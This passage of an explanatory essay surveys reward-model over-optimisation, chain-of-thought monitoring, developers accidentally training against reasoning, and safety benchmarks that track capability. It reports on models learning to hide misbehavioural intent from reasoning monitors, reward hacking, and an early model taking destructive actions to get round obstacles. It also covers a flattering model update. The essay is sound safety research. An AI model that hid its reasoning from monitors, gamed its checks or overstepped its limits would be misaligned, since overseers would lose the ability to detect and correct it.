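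Larger proxies and more data made the decline less severe, but a proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons was hardly better than guessing. The size of the language model mattered less than expected. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold score at almost the same distance from where they started.

RLHF's usual penalty for drifting from the starting model didn't solve the problem either. It had the same effect as stopping training early, and it didn't improve the gold score at a given distance from that model. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may depend on their training settings.

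Random error in the reward model can't explain the decline. If a proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, quality still rises on average by half as much as the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to optimisation reaching kinds of answers that weren't in the proxy's training data. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Similarly, a safety check that works well on ordinary models may fail on a model that has trained against it, because that model's outputs are unlike those the designers tested the check on.

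Best-of-*n* selection doesn't change a model's weights, but it still over-optimises the score. Keeping a check out of the training reward therefore isn't enough if developers then search thousands of candidates for the one that scores highest on that check. The 50% figure in the laboratory example depends on developers accepting the first model that passes a fixed threshold.

These experiments probably understate the problem. They use a gold model in place of people, so the results leave out cases where people's labels differ from what they want. Gao and colleagues also considered their models too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned against extrapolating to models that could.

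### What later studies added

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same kind of curve fits preference training without a separate reward model. The paper used GPT-4's judgements to measure quality, and correcting for answer length didn't remove the decline.

But optimising an imperfect score doesn't always reduce quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model which adds the same constant to every score gets every score wrong but still ranks the outputs perfectly. It also describes earlier work showing that, under different conditions, quality can keep rising, peak and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and later recover. The outcome depends on whether the errors favour the behaviour that optimisation makes more common.

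Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In their theory, the best achievable gain in quality grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log *M*, *K*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence the developer allows. Up to about *K* = log *M*, allowing more divergence helps. Beyond that, the data can't support any further gain, and the developer risks over-optimising. Extra data raises the ceiling very slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies √log *M* by only 1.4.

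Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters, and it fitted well. For the smallest proxy, though, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well (R² of 0.990 versus 0.992), so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than its slow growth. They leave tests with human preferences and with actual training of the language model to future work.

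In two other experiments from 2026, a separate test revealed problems that developers would otherwise have missed. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model trained on medical questions was rewarded for meeting a list of criteria. Its score on a different medical test peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while its training score climbed to 72%. The paper's remedy is to leave out part of the list during training.

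The decline in *Better Call Reward* (2026) was much worse. Training a legal-reasoning model raised its reward but lowered its accuracy on 320 held-back questions by 43 percentage points. The model went from right to wrong on 141 questions and from wrong to right on 4. Its answers also got longer, with more citations and legal jargon. A held-back test could have caught this early, because between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, accuracy on a smaller held-back set fell from 50% to 33% while the reward improved.

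A developer who stops training when the score on a held-back test peaks has used that test to choose the model, so that score will be slightly too high. An unbiased estimate requires another test that wasn't used to choose the model.

### Reasoning exposed to the reward by accident

A reasoning model's written working, or chain of thought (CoT), can also serve as a safety check, because models sometimes state in it that they intend to misbehave. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes this as promising but warns that it may be fragile. OpenAI reports that strong training pressure on the reasoning can teach a model to hide its intent while still misbehaving. *The Most Forbidden Technique* turns this into a rule that developers should never train on the technique they use to detect misbehaviour.

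Companies have broken this rule by accident. Anthropic disclosed in its *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) that a technical error had given the reward code access to Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning in about 8% of its reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic said it was uncertain how much this had changed the model's reasoning.

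Critics say the exposure makes the reasoning weaker evidence of what the model intends. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argues that developers might now miss misbehaviour, or mistake a deliberate act for an accident because the reasoning looks innocent. Later models that learn from these models' transcripts could inherit the problem. Redwood counts this as at least the second independent accident of its kind at Anthropic. It also notes that Anthropic's risk assessment didn't rely much on reading the reasoning, and it doubts that the accidents are the main reason Claude models seem to reveal less in their reasoning than OpenAI's.

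Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines a similar error that OpenAI later found in its own training. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, graders that could see the reasoning scored about 1.5% of the affected training data. OpenAI found no measurable effect on the grades, and its measure of how well monitors can read the model stayed roughly constant. The reviewer says this removed 80% of the concern that the news would otherwise have raised. The rest remains because an average can hide a rare change. For example, if a model had mentioned a worrying goal in one transcript out of a thousand and then stopped, both measures might have stayed the same.

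A model's reasoning may become less useful as a check over time, even if a company prevents every accident. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can give models more control over what their reasoning shows. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

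### Keeping a check informative

Anthropic describes a system with three layers, modelled on the usual division of data into training, validation and test sets. The outer layer is its monitoring and alignment audits, which developers never train against directly. When the outer layer reveals a problem, they build a small, fixed test that reproduces it and compare possible fixes on that test. The training data for the fix comes from a third source that resembles neither the outer layer nor the test.

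Early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes took destructive actions to get round an obstacle. Anthropic added training environments that penalised this. It designed them without checking them against any of its evaluations, so any improvement in real use should reflect something more general than practice on the test. The environments gave no reward for completing the task, because such a reward would have encouraged the model to take the same actions less visibly.

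The separation is incomplete because the outer layer's findings still influence what Anthropic trains on next. Anthropic warns that repeatedly adjusting training in response to an evaluation can have much the same effect as training on it. If a useless fix has a 10% chance of passing a test by luck, developers who try ten of them have a 65% chance of seeing at least one pass. A test loses value each time developers use it to choose between fixes, so they need new tests.

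Reward models also benefit from fresh data. If developers collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model between rounds, it gets to see the kinds of answers that the current policy gives. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same amount of optimisation into *k* rounds raises the final gold score by

β*d* log *k*.

Going from one round of retraining to two therefore helps as much as going from four to eight. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also concludes that retraining slows over-optimisation but helps less with each round. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends evaluating the finished system with human judgements kept out of training, safety tests, and prompts designed to make the model fail.

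Developers can sometimes train for the quality they want without training on the check they use to test for it. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) reward a model when its reasoning is informative about its own output. This requires no labels and no monitor, so a monitor can still be used as an independent test afterwards. The method improved monitoring in all three models they tried, whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. It is a practical compromise between the strict rule and the reply's case for training on some signs of alignment, though three deliberately altered models are a small sample.

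Developers can reserve a safety check for testing only if they know what has influenced training. Anthropic keeps public test sets out of its training data with canary strings, which are unique markers that let a program find and remove any document containing them. These markers don't help when the reward code reads something it shouldn't. To catch that problem, Redwood Research suggests inspecting 100 random examples of exactly what the reward code receives. If 8% of episodes are affected, the sample will almost certainly include one. But an earlier error at Anthropic affected fewer than one episode in 10,000, and a sample that size would have had at most a 1% chance of catching it.

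Redwood also suggests changing only the reasoning in a random set of episodes and checking whether the reward changes. A program can do this on a large scale, which makes rare errors easier to find. Redwood guesses that a process for catching most faulty environments would have taken a couple of weeks of one person's time. OpenAI found its own error with an automated system that scans training runs for graded reasoning.

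The records also have to cover the current model's predecessors. Anthropic trained Mythos Preview partly on transcripts from earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones, and the oldest of these had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A developer who checked only the latest training run would not find that incentive.

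## When a safety technique also makes products better

The leading AI companies all adopted RLHF, although no law required them to. It made their models less toxic and much more useful to customers. People who argue for a negative alignment tax want more safety techniques to spread this way. They assume that companies will keep building more capable AI whatever safety researchers prefer, because so much money depends on it. If they are right, a technique that only adds costs will depend on regulation or goodwill to spread, while competition will force companies to adopt one that improves the product.

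Their other main example is o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model. It was more capable than earlier models and did four times as well on a hard test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training). They credit both gains to rewarding each step of the model's reasoning, though OpenAI hadn't said whether it trained o1 that way.

The weak point in the argument is that a company can adopt a technique and leave out the safety, as with the models that Bai and colleagues trained only for helpfulness. Similarly, an agent that thinks through the consequences of its plans can check whether anyone will get hurt, or only whether the plan will work. Competition spreads the general method, but the safety check still takes a little extra work, though it should at least be easier to add once the method is in place.

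### Work that more people can't speed up

*A note about differential technological development* rejects a common defence of dual-use research, that it advances alignment more than capabilities. In its hypothetical example, aligning an artificial general intelligence (AGI) takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can split 900 of those into five-year pieces and work on them in parallel. The other 100 consist of four problems that take 25 years each, no matter how many people work on them. If AGI is 26 years away, a technique that brings it two years closer leaves only 24 years, too little time for those four problems, even if the technique also completes all the parallel work.

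How much this matters depends on whether alignment contains such slow problems and how far one technique can move the date, both of which are hard to measure. One commenter warned that the reasoning is vague enough to support any conclusion, so people will tend to conclude that their own work does good. That tendency is presumably stronger when the work also makes money for their employer.

### The dispute over RLHF research

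Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020, defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He had not expected simple versions of RLHF to be enough, because people can't always judge the consequences of what a model does, and a model might behave well until it was too late to stop it. But the methods he hoped would help, such as having AI systems debate each other, also depend on expensive human judgements. Before 2017, most researchers he talked to thought training on such judgements was impractical, so they had little interest in the harder problems that would follow. A working version of RLHF would let people study those problems in real systems.

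Christiano argues that work on RLHF did little to hasten dangerous AI. Training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well, so RLHF added little to what companies could sell. Other developers would have turned to RLHF anyway as it became more valuable. Safety researchers are also a small part of the field and aren't trying to speed it up.

He adds that delay has a downside. Without RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress would have been more abrupt once they realised their mistake. He expects most useful safety work to happen when researchers can study systems that are close to being dangerous, so a delay in the early years is less useful than it seems. In a footnote added later, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI closer by a few days. The two guesses are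 consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

Oliver Habryka replied that ChatGPT had just shown the opposite. He estimated that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI, mostly because of RLHF, and had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He also doubted that others would have developed RLHF soon. The only other comparable lab with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, where many of the same people worked.

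Christiano thought ChatGPT took off because anyone could easily talk to it, and because the public hadn't noticed how much models had improved since GPT-3. He pointed to the seemingly modest difference between two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Only the second had gone through reinforcement learning against a reward model. But this comparison probably understates what human feedback contributed, because OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that people rated highly.

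When Habryka and Christiano put numbers on their views, the gap narrowed. Habryka's $10 billion was 2% to 5% of what he took to be total annual investment, and Christiano was willing to accept that. Christiano guessed that releasing ChatGPT had brought powerful AI 1 to 4 weeks closer. Habryka put it at 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he expected more of the new money to go directly into AGI. He credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which would make RLHF's share at least 4 to 8 weeks.

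These are guesses, but even the higher ones wouldn't use up the one-year margin in the example of the four slow problems. Habryka also worried that a race between two huge companies brings in less cautious developers and may make regulation harder, effects that can't be measured in weeks.

Some new evidence then came from Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which was apparently trained without RLHF. Habryka judged the result "economically unviable", but another commenter blamed poor training, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not. The discussion also raised the possibility that RLHF matters less for producing good answers than for avoiding terrible ones, especially when users try to provoke them. If so, much of RLHF's commercial value came from its safety effect, which supports both the hope that companies will adopt such techniques and the fear that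 these techniques speed up AI.

Another critic argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work can't have done much good either. Christiano answered that doing it earlier gave researchers more time for the next steps. But he conceded that most of those steps hadn't worked well on models of GPT-3's generation, and that he had underestimated the necessary model size by a factor of about 100. Researchers could have waited and worked on something else in the meantime. This concession probably matters more to the case for early RLHF than the few weeks in dispute.

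### Choosing which abilities to speed up

Some safety researchers now want to make models more capable, but only at skills that safety research needs. *Anti-Slop Interventions?* gives one reason. If disaster is most likely to come from shoddy work by AI systems rather than deliberate scheming, then safety and capability researchers both benefit from improving that work.

Efforts to make models better at alignment research usually target philosophy and other kinds of reasoning where no program can check the answer. A critic argued in 2026 that this is a bad bet, because weakness in these areas also holds back AI research in general. The prompt "let's think step by step" began as a simple way to get better answers from existing models, and it helped lead to reasoning models. Faster progress also leaves less time for work that AI may not speed up much, such as getting a bill through Congress.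 A model that is good at alignment research is also of limited use until people can trust what it tells them.

A defender of the idea replied that skills are easier to separate than this suggests. Someone could teach a model Ainu, a language with very few living speakers, without making it much better at ethics or mathematics. Companies also spend so much on automating AI research that a small philosophy project would add little. The defender worried more about skills that would help an AI take over and that companies aren't already trying to improve, such as finding flaws in the measures meant to control it.

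Both sides agreed that a new training method is likely to spread to other uses, so the case for selective acceleration is stronger for a set of philosophical examples than for a better method of training on them. Developers could test that case by training a model on such examples and checking whether it also gets better at AI research.

### How many safety tests measure ability

Christiano warned against assuming that progress on RLHF is progress on alignment. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues investigated a similar problem with benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. They used the term "safetywashing" for presenting a gain in ability as a gain in safety, and asked which safety benchmarks make this easy.

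They first gave each model a single ability score, based on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and language. They rescaled the results so that each test had an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score is then a weighted sum,

ability of model *i* = *w*₁*z*ᵢ₁ + *w*₂*z*ᵢ₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*ᵢ₁₂,

where *z*ᵢⱼ is model *i*'s rescaled result on test *j*. A standard method called principal component analysis chooses the weights that spread the models out as much as possible, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. If the weights were equal, a model one standard deviation above average on every test would score about 3.5. For the 26 chat models in the study, this single score captured 71% of the variation in the test results.

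Ren and colleagues then compared the models' order on ability with their order on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's rank correlation. Without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / [*n*(*n*² − 1)],

where *n* is the number of models. Suppose the five models that rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on ability rank 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4 on safety. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ is 0.8. Identical orders give 1, and opposite orders give −1. A higher safety result always means a safer model.

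| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Giving answers people prefer (MT-Bench) | 0.79 |
| Treating groups equally in decisions (Discrim-Eval) | 0.33 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
| Not simply agreeing with the user | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

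Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked general ability. Scores on most tests of bias and resistance to jailbreaks did not, and more capable models did worse on sycophancy and dangerous knowledge. The one-half figure depends on what counts as a safety benchmark. Ren and colleagues included GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that most developers would already call an ability test, because researchers use it to study how people might supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

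They treat correlations below 0.4 as low, and note that the ability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with each other. Using 0.68 as the standard for calling a safety test an ability test is slightly generous, because if the combined score captures 71% of the variation, a typical ability test should have a correlation of roughly 0.84 with it (the square root of 0.71). MT-Bench comes close to 0.84. Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, has a correlation of 0.62 and is harder to classify.

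### What the correlation leaves open

A high correlation means a developer could probably raise the safety score by building a larger model, without doing any safety work. A better score from a new model is therefore weak evidence that its safety training improved. But the new model can still be safer. For example, a model that knows more medicine is less likely to recommend a fatal dose.

A high correlation across models also doesn't mean that a benchmark is useless for comparing safety techniques on one model. The Brier score, for example, measures how well a model's stated confidence matches what happens. Suppose one model is 60% sure of every answer and right 60% of the time, and another is 95% sure and right 95% of the time. Both models' confidence matches their accuracy exactly, but the usual breakdown of the score includes an uncertainty term, *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.24 for the first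 model and about 0.05 for the second. Across language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of only 0.20.

A rank correlation also doesn't show the size of an effect. It can be 1 even if the most capable model is only slightly safer than the least capable one. Ren and colleagues also refer to a benchmark's "slope", but nostalgebraist, commenting on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), pointed out that their methods section doesn't define it.

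A correlation also doesn't identify the cause. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) notes that benchmark scores rise together either because they measure one ability or because several abilities improve over the same years, so it adjusts for release date. Safety training has also changed over time, so some of the correlation in *Safetywashing* could arise because newer models have both better safety training and more ability.

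### Newer tests of the same claim

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) come closest to a replication in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for the main analysis. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with ability tests than with other tests of the same kind, though some of those correlations were negative. The main findings held for models released before and after October 2024.

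Refusal and over-refusal tests were clear exceptions. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless ones, so these tests measured something other than general ability. The bias results were less reassuring than in the earlier study. Accuracy on BBQ, a set of questions that invite stereotypes, correlated more closely with reasoning than with other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report with a new model.

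Desai and colleagues also found that the way a test is scored affects the correlations. Tests graded by a language model correlated with each other more strongly than tests of the same concept did. Some of the apparent link between safety and ability may therefore come from similar test formats.

In tests of agent safety, the correlation between scores and general knowledge can change greatly with the metric and the models included. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined R-Judge, which asks models to identify unsafe behaviour in records of other agents' work. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, correlated with general knowledge at 0.71. For the share of safe records that models correctly called safe, the correlation was only 0.16. It had been 0.85 with the first nine models, which is a reason for caution about any study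 of a few dozen models.

A low or negative correlation with capability doesn't make a safety test good. The AgentHarm benchmark counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so an incompetent agent can score well. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures models' tendency to choose dangerous actions, found a correlation of about 0.10 with general quality. That supports treating inclination and ability as separate, but developers still need to check that the test predicts what models do in real use.

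### How a protective setting can drift

A safety score can also come from the software around a model. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored a perfect 1.00 only because filters in the companies' services blocked the prompts before they reached the models. Such filters can be very effective, but a company can change them quickly without retraining the model.

Suppose the team that owns a filter is judged on how many customers complete their tasks. It tries a looser threshold on a million conversations, and wrongly blocked conversations fall from 20,000 to 5,000. One conversation in five million is dangerous, and the looser filter misses 40% of these, up from 10%. There is about a 92% chance that it misses none during the trial. If so, the change will look like a pure improvement, and the team will have good reason to loosen the threshold again. Over a billion conversations,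 though, the looser filter lets through 80 dangerous ones instead of 20.

The numbers in this argument are invented, and there seems to be no public record of a team loosening a guard in quite this way. Two documented cases come close. OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update because users liked it. Ren and colleagues describe how early research on recognising corrupted images used measures that controlled for general ability, but later work moved towards measures that improved as models became more capable. They expect popular safety benchmarks to come under the same pressure.

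As with rarely needed scaffold rules, tests that target the danger would reveal the problem. On 1,000 staged dangerous conversations, the stricter filter would miss about 100 and the looser one about 400. Someone who isn't judged on completed tasks should then decide whether the extra convenience is worth the additional misses.
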